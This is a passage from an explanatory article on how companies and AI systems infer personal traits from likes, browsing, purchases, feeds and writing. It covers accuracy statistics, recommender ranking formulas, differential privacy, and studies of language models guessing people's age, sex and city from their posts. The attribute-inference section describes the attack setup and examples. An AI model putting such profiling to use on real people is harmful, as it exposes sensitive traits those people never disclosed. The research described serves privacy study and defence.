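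The study is weaker evidence about people who hide a trait. The researchers took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field of each user's profile, so every man they labelled gay had already said so on Facebook. A gay man who claimed to be interested in women counted as heterosexual. Men like him have the most to lose from a correct prediction, and their likes may well differ from those of openly gay men.

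### What the accuracy figures mean

The figures in the table are AUCs, which people often misread. An AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who has the trait than to a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The abstract describes the model as distinguishing gay from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of men, one gay and one heterosexual, and the model has to pick out which is which. The 88% is therefore not the share of individual men the model labels correctly, though the phrase is easy to read that way.

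High accuracy alone would be unimpressive, because only 4.3% of the men in the data were labelled gay. A program that called every man heterosexual would be right 95.7% of the time but useless, with an AUC of 0.5. Researchers report the AUC because it measures how well a model can tell apart two men, one from each group, and labelling everyone the same does not raise it. But a company looking at a single user has no such pair to compare.

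For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.39 for intelligence. They pointed out that 0.43 was close to the 0.50 they would expect between two sets of scores if people took the openness questionnaire twice. That comparison makes likes seem somewhat more predictive than they are, because a correlation as low as 0.50 is not hard to match. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.40 means the model would correctly pick the more extraverted of two random people about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

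Richer data has improved predictions, but only modestly. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024) summarises two meta-analyses of predicting personality from social media. In one, the correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. The other, by Marengo and Montag in 2020, found an average correlation of about 0.3, with better results when researchers combined several kinds of data and added demographic details. These figures are too old to show what the AI models of 2026 could do with the same records, or with a person's own writing.

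Researchers can now use a wider range of data. A 2022 survey, *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, describes a study in which researchers inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people. Another group trained models on Facebook likes, then used the models to predict age, gender, religion and political views from search queries. A search company might therefore be able to learn patterns from another company's users and use them to predict traits that its own users never disclosed.

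Some researchers describe these predictions in much stronger terms. The introduction to *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* (2023) refers to "almost clairvoyant-like powers" and to algorithms that judge our personalities better than our loved ones do. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 are far too weak to justify the first description. The claim about loved ones may be true, but they are probably not very good at guessing questionnaire scores either.

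### Rare traits and false alarms

Even an accurate model will be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait is rare enough. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 10,000 have a trait, and a model flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. The model would flag 160 people correctly and 980 wrongly.

- 200 people have the trait, and the model flags 160 of them.
- 9,800 people do not have it, and the model flags 980 of them.
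- It flags 1,140 people in total, and 160 / 1,140 is about 14%.

So 86% of the flagged people do not have the trait. The false alarms outnumber the hits because 49 times as many people lack the trait as have it. The model is not unusually bad. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, its AUC is about 0.93, higher than the 0.88 for distinguishing gay from heterosexual men.

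The company can flag fewer people by requiring a higher score. But with the same bell curves, if the required score were high enough that half of the flagged people had the trait, the model would find fewer than 80 of the 200 people who have it.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on how the prediction is used. An advertiser who shows the flagged people an ad will reach seven times as many people with the trait as one who picks the same number at random, and a wasted ad costs very little. An employer or a police force that treats the flag as a fact will be wrong about six in seven of the people flagged. A country that punishes homosexuality might act on such a prediction, and Kosinski and colleagues warned that even an incorrect one could threaten somebody's freedom or life.

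### How accurate commercial audiences are

Advertisers can buy such predictions from data brokers. A broker collects browsing records from many websites, guesses each visitor's characteristics, and sells groups such as "males 25–35" or "sports interested". Some guesses are simple, for example that a visitor to make-up sites is a woman. Neumann and Tucker report in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* that 76% of firms buy data on age, 61% on gender and 50% on household income.

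In 2016, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield checked more than 90 of these audiences, from 19 brokers, for their paper *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (2019). They matched the brokers' cookies with members of a survey panel who had reported their age, gender and interests. The table compares the average share of each audience that belonged there with the share the researchers expected by chance.

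| Audience | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.3% | 50% |
| Men aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

Accuracy for men was apparently worse than chance. Part of the reason may be that families share computers. Accuracy was 37.2% in households with children and 51.4%, barely better than chance, in those without. It also varied widely between brokers, from 25.7% to 62.7%.

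The comparisons with chance are less reliable than the accuracy percentages. The 50% chance rate for men is correct only if half the panel members were men. If the panel had more women than men, random guessing would also have scored below 50%. The chance rate for men aged 25–54 has a clearer problem. Most brokers did not sell exactly that age range, so the researchers usually had to test men aged 25–44, who make up only about 18% of internet users according to the age shares in the paper. Compared with 18%, an accuracy of 24.4% looks slightly better than chance instead of slightly worse.

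The interest audiences did better, but they were broadly defined. Anyone who played, followed, watched or wanted to read about any sport counted as "sports interested". For travel, the researchers used the share of Australians with a passport as a deliberately low estimate of chance. The true improvement over guessing could therefore be smaller than the improvement shown in the table.

In a separate test, six companies that run automated ad campaigns had to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25–54, using whatever data and websites they liked. On average, 59% of the ads reached the right group (range 40–72%), more than twice the 26.5% expected by chance. But targeting raised the price of an ordinary banner ad by 151%, more than the 123% gain in accuracy, so it was worth the money only for expensive formats such as video.

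*Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, a 2023 study by Neumann and Tucker of ads meant for people who make decisions about computer systems, found that broker audiences did worse than both an advertiser's or publisher's own demographic data and ads placed according to the content of the page. Schmidt was talking about Google, which has its own records of what signed-in users search for, watch and click on, so the brokers' poor results do not show that Google's predictions are equally poor.

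### Target and the pregnant teenager

The best-known example of a company inferring a secret is the American retailer Target working out that a high-school student was pregnant. Her father complained angrily at a store near Minneapolis that Target had sent her coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The manager apologised, and phoned a few days later to apologise again. The father said he had since talked to his daughter, and she was due in August.

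Target tried to predict pregnancy from customers' purchases. Its statistician Andrew Pole described the project at a conference in October 2010, the same month as Schmidt's remark. Harvard D3's *Big Data and Retail* explains the method. Pole took women who had told Target they were pregnant by signing up for its baby-shower registry, and studied how their purchases changed as the due date approached. For example, they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. Target could then look for similar patterns among women who had not signed up.

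The story about the father is much less well documented. Charles Duhigg told it in the New York Times in February 2012, and the passage reprinted in MPR News' *What companies know about your shopping habits* (2012) attributes it to an employee who took part in the conversation. The passage does not name the employee, the father or the daughter, and it does not mention what she had bought or whether Pole's model had anything to do with the coupons. Forbes then ran a headline saying that Target had figured out a teenager was pregnant before her father did, and the story spread around the world.

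Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to speak and later introduced Duhigg to him. Siegel called the link between the coupons and the prediction project "unsubstantiated". He organised conferences on predictive analytics, so he had an interest in calming people down, but he is right that Duhigg's account only implies the link. He also noted that Target disguised its baby offers by mixing them with unrelated products, so the father should not have noticed anything. That objection holds only if Target was already doing this when it sent the coupons.

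Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, gives a better reason for doubt, from the data analyst Kaiser Fung. Nobody hears about the women who received the same coupons and were not pregnant. Perhaps everybody on the mailing list got them. Fung also suggested that Target mixed the offers because it knew many recipients would not be pregnant, and a booklet of only baby products would have been wasted on them. Harford's own retelling shows how the story becomes more definite as it is repeated, since it says Target inferred the daughter's pregnancy from her purchases of unscented wipes and magnesium supplements. The anecdote may well be true, but it is one correct prediction with no count of the wrong ones, so it cannot show how accurate the model was.

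### Whether phones listen to conversations

Many people have talked about a product, seen an ad for it soon afterwards and concluded that their phone was listening. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018) that this was "probably a rational fear", because apps can use a phone's microphone and phones send out a lot of data.

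Wilson was part of the team that tested it in *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018). They examined the code of 17,260 Android apps and found that 43.8% asked for permission to use the microphone. They then ran 9,100 of the apps on real phones for up to 16 minutes each, while software tapped the screen at random. They decrypted the data each app sent and searched it for sound, pictures and video. They found no app sending audio, but some apps contained other companies' code that recorded the screen and uploaded the recording without needing the user's permission.

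The test could have missed some kinds of listening. It used random taps, which cannot log in to an account, so parts of many apps never ran. The researchers did not check what apps did in the background, when secret listening would be most useful. Their software could not recognise raw audio, although an app would be unlikely to send such large files. Two voice assistants turned speech into text on the phone and uploaded only the text, and a search for sound files would not catch an app that secretly did the same. The study is also from 2018 and did not cover iPhones. It is good evidence against the idea that thousands of apps routinely upload recordings, but weaker evidence against a few apps listening in ways that are harder to detect.

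Some apps did use the microphone to track people. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research that found 234 Android apps constantly listening for ultrasonic beacons. Shops and websites can play these sounds, which are too high for people to hear, to identify nearby phones. The apps listened for beacons rather than conversations, but their users could reasonably have felt spied on.

Coincidence probably explains many of the stories. Suppose somebody sees 50 ads a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching something they recently talked about. They would see about 18 matching ads a year, and would remember those far better than the other 18,000. In practice, matches should be more common than this, because people talk about the same things they search for and buy. An ad for tents may follow a conversation about camping because someone in the conversation had looked up campsites the day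 before.

### Predicting an interest and knowing a thought

Kosinski's model predicted many traits better than chance, and even the brokers mostly did so for interests. Schmidt's phrase "what you're thinking about" suggests something more specific, and much of this evidence is not relevant to it. A broker can correctly list somebody as interested in sport without knowing whether they are thinking about tonight's match or something else.

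*Linking Human And Machine Behavior* (2021) argues that monitoring people's online behaviour constructs attributes instead of revealing real ones. This is hard to accept for age, since people have a date of birth whatever a data broker guesses. It is a fair account of "travel interested", a category that exists because advertisers wanted to buy it and whose membership depends on the cutoff someone chose.

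Likes are also a poor guide to anything that changes quickly, as thoughts do. The weakest correlation Kosinski and colleagues reported was 0.17, for satisfaction with life. They suggested that the questionnaire partly picked up people's mood on the day, whereas likes build up over a long period. Relationship status was harder to predict than gender, possibly for the same reason.

A search log is more up to date, but people's searches can be a poor guide to the facts about them. Google learned this from Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate the spread of influenza in the United States. It worked well for several winters, with a delay of only a day, but then overestimated the number of flu-like illnesses by almost a factor of two. Harford suggests that alarming news stories in December 2012 may have led healthy people to search for flu. In that case, the searches showed what those people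 were thinking about, but Google wrongly treated them as signs of illness. Harford's other possible explanation is that Google had started suggesting diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, and that these suggestions prompted some of the searches for flu.

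## How recommender systems predict what a person will do next

Flu Trends' accuracy depended on identifying why people were searching. A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will respond to and ranks them accordingly. It can do this without identifying the user's reasons. If people who watch one washing-machine repair video usually watch another, the system can suggest the second without data on whether the viewer has a broken machine or repairs them for a living. The system can also check its prediction quickly, because the viewer either watches the video or doesn't.

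### From the event log to a shortlist

Recommender systems learn from an event log. Each entry records a user, an item, an action and a time, such as user 512 watching 40 seconds of video 9031 at 8:15 p.m. Pausing over a post or scrolling past it also creates an entry, even if the user doesn't press anything.

A large service has too many items to examine each one carefully whenever somebody opens the app, so most services make a rough shortlist and then rank it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one model that cut millions of videos to a few hundred candidates and another that ranked them. According to Downes, in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, the models had about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and learned from hundreds of billions of examples.

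The shortlist depends on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers standing for a user or an item, arranged so that similar users or items have similar lists. The 100 component scores that Kosinski and colleagues calculated from each person's likes were a simple kind of embedding. YouTube treated the choice of the next video as a classification problem with millions of possible answers, as del Río explains in *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations* (2016). The probability that a user with embedding u watches video i next is

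P(i | u) = exp(u · vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · vⱼ)

where vᵢ is the video's embedding and the sum runs over every video j. The dot product u · vᵢ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. This formula, called a softmax, turns the dot products into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose a user's embedding is (2, 1) and the service has only three videos: camping at (1, 0), football at (0, 1) and make-up at (−0.5, 1). The dot products are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what any of them mean. Training starts with random values and adjusts them, event by event, so that users get higher dot products with the videos they watched than with those they did not. When somebody opens the app, the service just looks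 for the items with the largest dot products.

X, formerly Twitter, still uses this method to find posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. X (2026) explains in the notes to its published code that one half of the model turns the user's characteristics and history into an embedding, the other half does the same for posts, and the system retrieves the closest matches.

### How the ranking score works

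The ranking model examines the shortlist more closely. For every candidate, X's model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The system then combines the estimates:

score = Σₐ wₐ × P(a)

where P(a) is the predicted probability of action a, and wₐ is a weight that the company chooses. In August 2026 X published the weights it was using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. "Not interested" had a weight of −43.2, and reporting the post had −234.

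Many people concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score.

Here are two invented videos, scored with three of X's weights and then again with a lower weight for replies.

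| Video | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score if reply = 5 | Score if reply = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| Political argument | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.152 | 0.032 |

With X's weights, the argument ranks first, with a score of 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 − 43.2 × 0.004 = 0.152. With a reply weight of 3, the recipe ranks first, even though the predictions about the user are the same. A feed therefore reflects what the company wants people to do as well as what it has inferred about them, and a strange recommendation doesn't necessarily mean the inference was wrong.

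In 2016, YouTube instead ranked videos by expected watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) explains that ranking by click probability rewards misleading titles on videos that people soon abandon. X has kept adjusting its weights. By December 2026, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code.

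X also changes the scores after adding them up. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the August code, explains that a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and that posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. Of a few thousand candidates, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed.

The user's reactions then go into the event log and become training data. The log can't include reactions to posts the user never saw. X partly addresses this by occasionally lifting a little-seen post from a small account to around 15th or 16th place to see how people respond. But no service can learn from its own log about interests that people pursue elsewhere. Downes complained that YouTube's suggestions "reflect my YouTube interests, but not my wider interests".

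### Histories as sequences

Until recently, engineers chose which facts about a user to give a ranking model. They calculated thousands of them, such as how often the person had clicked on items about a given topic. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that mostly did without such calculations. Meta put each user's items and actions into one chronological sequence and trained a model to continue it, much as a language model continues a sentence.

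A short sequence might consist of a tent review the person watched, a stove review they liked and a make-up lesson they skipped. To make a shortlist, the model predicts the next item. To rank a candidate, the system adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model predicts what the person will do with it. Meta called this a generative recommender, although it generates predictions of behaviour, not text or video.

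In tests on past data, the item the user went on to choose was among the older system's 100 candidates 29.0% of the time. The new system included it 36.9% of the time with 100 candidates and 62.4% with 500. These results are impressive for a service with a huge, constantly changing stock of items, but the new system's top 100 still usually left out the item the user chose.

The largest models had 1.5 trillion parameters, but it would be misleading to compare this with the size of a language model. A table with 512 numbers for each of 10 billion items would by itself contain over five trillion. The computing power used in training is a better comparison, and Meta put it close to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. More computing also brought steady improvement. Zhai and colleagues fitted the share of successful 100-item shortlists with

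hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 ln C

where C is the amount of training computation. Doubling C adds 0.0195 × ln 2, or about 1.4 percentage points, however large the model already is. Each further point therefore costs more than the last. Su (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, found similarly regular patterns across more than 40 changes to three families of recommender, so Meta's engineers can estimate from small experiments whether a change will be worth making at full size.

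Other companies followed. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, replaced its separate shortlisting and ranking models with one generative model in *OneRec* (2025). The new model cost 10.6% as much to run as the old system, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025). *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) then covered Kuaishou's two busiest feeds, which have 400 million daily users. YouTube took a language model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on viewing histories, representing each video with a short code derived from its content. *PLUM* (2025) reports that YouTube has launched the resulting model.

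Some newer systems keep at least part of the older arrangement. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a generative model on Kuaishou's Brazilian app Kwai that supplies the candidates for 57% of what people see, while separate models still rank them. *LazFormer* (2026) describes a sequence model used only for ranking, on the home page of a large online shop.

| System | Where it ran | Change in a live test |
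|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Meta, ranking | Main engagement measure +12.4%, main consumption measure +4.4% |
| *OneRec* | Kuaishou main page | Watch time +1.68% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Two Kuaishou feeds | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Kwai Brazil | Time in app +0.37% |
| *LazFormer* | Online shop | Product-page views +5.21%, value of sales +9.85% |

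The rows are not comparable, because each company measured something different against its own earlier system. Not all of the gains come from the switch to sequences. In the *OneRec Technical Report*, the generative model alone increased time in the app by 0.01% and 0.06%, less than the 0.1% that Kuaishou regards as statistically significant. Nearly all the improvement came from adding another model that scored the generated suggestions and picked the best.

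Small percentage gains matter to these companies because they have so many users. Kuaishou's main app has over 400 million daily users who spend more than two hours a day on it, and a gain of 0.1% is usually enough to justify a new model, according to *PSG* (2026). Applied to time spent, that is about seven seconds a day per person, or 800,000 hours a day across all users.

A live test measures how a recommender changes people's behaviour, which is not quite the same as how well it predicts that behaviour. People may spend longer in an app because its recommendations match their interests better or because it has become harder to stop using. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) measures prediction separately by running a one-billion-parameter model alongside the existing system for a million users without showing them its suggestions. Such a test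 can show whether the model predicts better, but not whether users would have been happier with its suggestions.

### Sensitive traits without labels

A recommender can act on a sensitive trait that isn't in its records. Suppose somebody watches several videos about the side effects of chemotherapy. People with similar histories went on to watch videos about wigs and scarves, so the system recommends those. It has treated the viewer as a probable cancer patient, although it has no field called "cancer" and no employee decided to look for the disease.

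Removing the obvious fields does not necessarily prevent this. Meta's full model received slowly changing facts such as demographics, languages and cities as part of the sequence. Zhai and colleagues tried a version that received only the items a person had interacted with. Its error was 0.0006 higher on the main engagement measure, where Meta considers a difference of 0.001 significant, but 0.0258 higher on the main consumption measure. This suggests that for some predictions a person's behaviour already contains most of what a demographic field would add, although the test did not examine any sensitive trait by itself.

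The paper argues that relying on fewer kinds of data could make recommenders "much more privacy friendly". This is true of data that a company stops collecting, but the remaining sequence is still a detailed history of one person's behaviour. The AOL searches showed how revealing such a history can be, even without a name or an age attached.

All this makes it hard to give a useful answer to a user who asks to see their profile. The service can provide the event log, which is readable but may run to thousands of lines, and the embedding, a list of numbers such as 0.31, −1.07, 0.44. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning. If the service applied the same rotation to all its user and item embeddings, every number could change while every dot product, and so every shortlist, stayed the same. The service could truthfully say that it had recorded nothing about the user's health or sexuality,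 but anyone with the embeddings, and the answers of a few thousand users who had disclosed such a trait, could fit a regression like Kosinski's and might predict it for everybody else.

X's openness has the same limit. Alongside the August code, it began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets people download a file showing how the ranking system has treated their account and posts. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that users must have posted at least ten times in the past month to use it. The file may help people who suspect that X is hiding their posts, but it is of little use to readers who want to know what X has inferred about them. A more informative file would list X's predictions about the user, or show how their feed would change if X ignored part of their history.

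### How quickly a feed adapts

The best-known test of how quickly a recommender system learns a user's interests is from 2021, when the Wall Street Journal ran automated accounts on TikTok. The reporters gave each account an interest, which it expressed by lingering on some videos and skipping others. TikTok detected one account's interest in sadness after about 36 minutes of viewing, and from then on 93% of the videos it showed the account were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests. The objection is fair. An account that reacts to only one subject is the easiest kind to predict, so 36 minutes is a fast case. It is still much less time than Google's Location Alerts needed in 2009 to learn where somebody lived and worked.

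Judging by its code, X's system can reuse a scored list of candidate posts for three minutes, so refreshing the page during that time may make little difference. After that, it recalculates the scores from the user's latest actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that X also keeps a lasting embedding for each user, so a change in habits should alter the feed without erasing everything the model learned earlier. The code includes an option, off by default, that shows newcomers almost no posts from strangers until X knows more about each new user.

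### Engagement and what users say they want

Schmidt said in 2010 that most people wanted Google to tell them what they should be doing next. A recommender predicts what they will do next, and people don't always endorse what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this difference on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, for each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

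Users said they wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, a unit that measures how much the ratings typically vary. For political tweets, they rated Twitter's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The political tweets Twitter selected were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so spending more time there did not mean that people preferred what they saw.

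A more recent study suggests that the problem persisted after Twitter changed its name and algorithm. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, then compared the posts in their ranked feeds with those from accounts they followed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with things they disagree with, which the system counts as interest. X's formula gives a probable reply ten times the weight of a probable like, whether the reply is friendly or angry. The article also says that the feed "quickly" becomes misaligned, but comparing two feeds cannot show how long that took.

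Asking users what they want has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted the roughly 20 tweets they had for each person according to that person's answers. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With so few tweets to choose from, the researchers could not tell whether people would have welcomed more civil opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and each rating reflected a single moment. People may also say they want serious news because it sounds respectable, so their answers are an imperfect guide to what is good for them. The results are still good evidence that correctly predicting what someone will do next can be a poor guide to what they want.

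Some platforms have used signals that people give more deliberately. In 2023 Twitter gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback such as "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed this because people could improve their feeds by saying what they disliked. It also warned that rewarding time spent looking would promote "trashy content" that people can't help staring at. X now gives a small positive weight, 0.004, to each second it expects a user to spend on a post.

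### Federated learning and differential privacy

Engineers have two main techniques for training models on personal data with less risk to the people in it. Federated learning keeps the raw data on users' devices. Google began testing it in its Android keyboard in 2017, and it works in rounds:

1. The company's server sends the current model to a group of phones.
2. Each phone trains the model a little on its own user's data.
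3. The phone sends back the resulting changes to the model, but not the data.
4. The server averages the changes from all the phones, updates the model and starts again.

The changes can themselves reveal information about a person. In a simple recommender, training on somebody's history alters the embeddings of the videos they watched, so a list of altered embeddings is close to a list of those videos. Companies can reduce this risk by encrypting the changes so that the server can decrypt only their total across many phones.

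Even a total can betray an unusual person, and so can the finished model. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that are identical except that one of them includes an extra record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

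Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0, the record makes no difference, and nobody can learn anything about it from the model. The maximum factor is about 1.11 if ε is 0.1, about 2.72 if ε is 1, and nearly 3,000 if ε is 8.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain record was in the training data. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure that it was. This limit is 52.5% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for an ε of 1 and 99.97% for an ε of 8, so a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε tells users little about how well their data is protected.

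The protection also depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one click, an ε of 0.1 protects each click well. But the limits for separate clicks multiply, so for somebody with 100 clicks the factor could be as high as e¹⁰, about 22,000. Recommenders learn from long histories, so their users need a guarantee that treats everything one person has done as a single record.

Even a strong guarantee of differential privacy does not stop the service from making predictions about a person. A model can learn from other people that viewers of chemotherapy videos often go on to watch videos about wigs. The service can then apply this pattern to a new viewer whose history was not in the training data. Kosinski's regressions worked the same way. Differential privacy limits what a model might reveal about the people in its training data, but most of the inferences that worried Schmidt's critics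 come from applying a model to data the company already has about a user.

A company also cannot easily extend the guarantee to the user's own embedding. With a small ε, what the person had watched could have almost no effect on the embedding, which would make it useless for personalisation. The company can instead keep the embedding on the user's phone and choose recommendations there, so that its servers never receive it. The phone would still predict the same things about its owner, but the company would no longer have a central list of the predictions to search, sell or hand over.

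## How language models infer personal facts from writing and photographs

A recommender system stores what it has learned about a person as numbers that nobody can read, but a language model can state similar guesses in plain English. Given somebody's forum posts, it may reply that the writer is probably a woman in her forties who lives in Melbourne, and list the phrases behind each guess. Researchers call this attribute inference, which means working out a personal fact from text or pictures that do not state it.

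### How a phrase gives away a city

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, define the task formally. An attacker takes a text t and places it between fixed instructions to make a prompt P(t). The instructions list the attributes the attacker wants, such as age, sex and city. The model M returns a guess for each of them:

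M(P(t)) = {(a₁, ŷ₁), …, (aₖ, ŷₖ)}

where aⱼ is an attribute and ŷⱼ is the model's guess. Accuracy is the share of guesses that match the true values, counted over every person and attribute in the test. A model that gets one writer's city and sex right but their age wrong has an accuracy of two thirds. Some researchers also report top-three accuracy, which lets the model make three guesses and counts the answer as right if any of them is correct.

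The best-known example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). Someone complains online about a nasty junction on their commute: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand side of the road, and is particularly associated with Melbourne. The comment doesn't name a place, but OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly identified the city.

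Some invented numbers show why such a small clue can be enough. Suppose a forum has 10 million users, of whom 100,000 live in Melbourne. One in 1,000 of the Melburnians mentions hook turns, compared with one in a million of the other users. That makes 100 mentions from Melbourne and about 10 from everyone else, so a person who mentions hook turns has a 91% chance of living in Melbourne. Further clues multiply the odds, which is why a long history of harmless posts can reveal more than any single post. If the same person uses another phrase that is ten times as common in Melbourne as elsewhere, and the two clues are independent, the odds rise from about 10 to 1 to about 100 to 1.

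### The 2023 test on Reddit

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read the profiles themselves and noted whatever they could tell about each person's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, relationship status and income. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses matched most often for sex (97.8%) and least often for income (62.5%). They matched 86.2% of the time for location, which the model had to name without a list of options.

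The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling. They estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as a human reader and worked 240 times as fast. The researchers could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from, such as one about Houston, whereas the models saw only the comments. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%.

The 85.5% figure means that when a careful reader could tell something about a writer, GPT-4 usually could too. Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 facts, but the researchers scored the models only on the 1,066 of which they were at least "quite certain", or about two per person. They had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal things about themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 could discover 85% of the facts about an ordinary Reddit user.

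The researchers' labels are also guesses. If a man posts about knitting and both the researchers and the model guess that he is a woman, the test would count the model's answer as correct.

### Newer measurements

The researchers did not publish the Reddit profiles, to protect the people in them. Many later studies instead use SynthPAI, a collection of Reddit-style comments that language models wrote as invented people. Each character has a set age, job and other traits from the start, so the right answers are known. But a model asked to write as a nurse from Leeds may include the stock details that another model would use to infer the writer's job and city, so the task could be easier than it is with real people.

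*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of data, SynthPAI and comments from 208 real Reddit users who had put their age or sex in the tag beside their username. The researchers first removed comments that disclosed these facts directly.

| Study | Model | Writers | Attributes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | GPT-4 | 520 Reddit users | 8 | 85.5% |
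| Yan and colleagues | GPT-4o | SynthPAI | 8 | 70.6% |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SynthPAI | 8 | 67.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o | SynthPAI | 8 | 86.7–88.7% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 208 Reddit users | Age and sex | 84.6–92.1% |

In two of these rows, the same model scores 71% and nearly 90% on the same collection. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 facts and accepted any compatible answer, such as an age range that contained the right age or a broader area that contained the right town. A difference of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at inferring personal facts.

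The results for the 208 Reddit users are the most convincing, because the labels came from the users themselves. They cover only two attributes, though, and always guessing the more common sex would be right at least half the time. A third profiling method scored only 57.0%, mainly because it failed on the longest histories. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so even studies published in 2026 may understate what newer models can do.

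Newer models also make confident mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The teenager had written formally, while the 45-year-old had joked about ice hockey tickets. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 did no better than guessing, yet their average confidence was between 73% and 88%. When Lee removed the three options and asked for ages, even the best model gave an acceptable estimate for the teenager only a third of the time.

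Lee used only three texts, chosen because they went against stereotype, so the study can't show how often models make this mistake. It does show that they can make it by treating formal writing as a sign of age. A model may also add details without evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured this in 12 models writing personalised content from a few facts about a user, and found an average over-inference rate of 41.6%. Readers of a model-written profile therefore can't rely on its fluency or stated confidence to tell sound guesses from invented ones.

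### What has changed since predictions from likes

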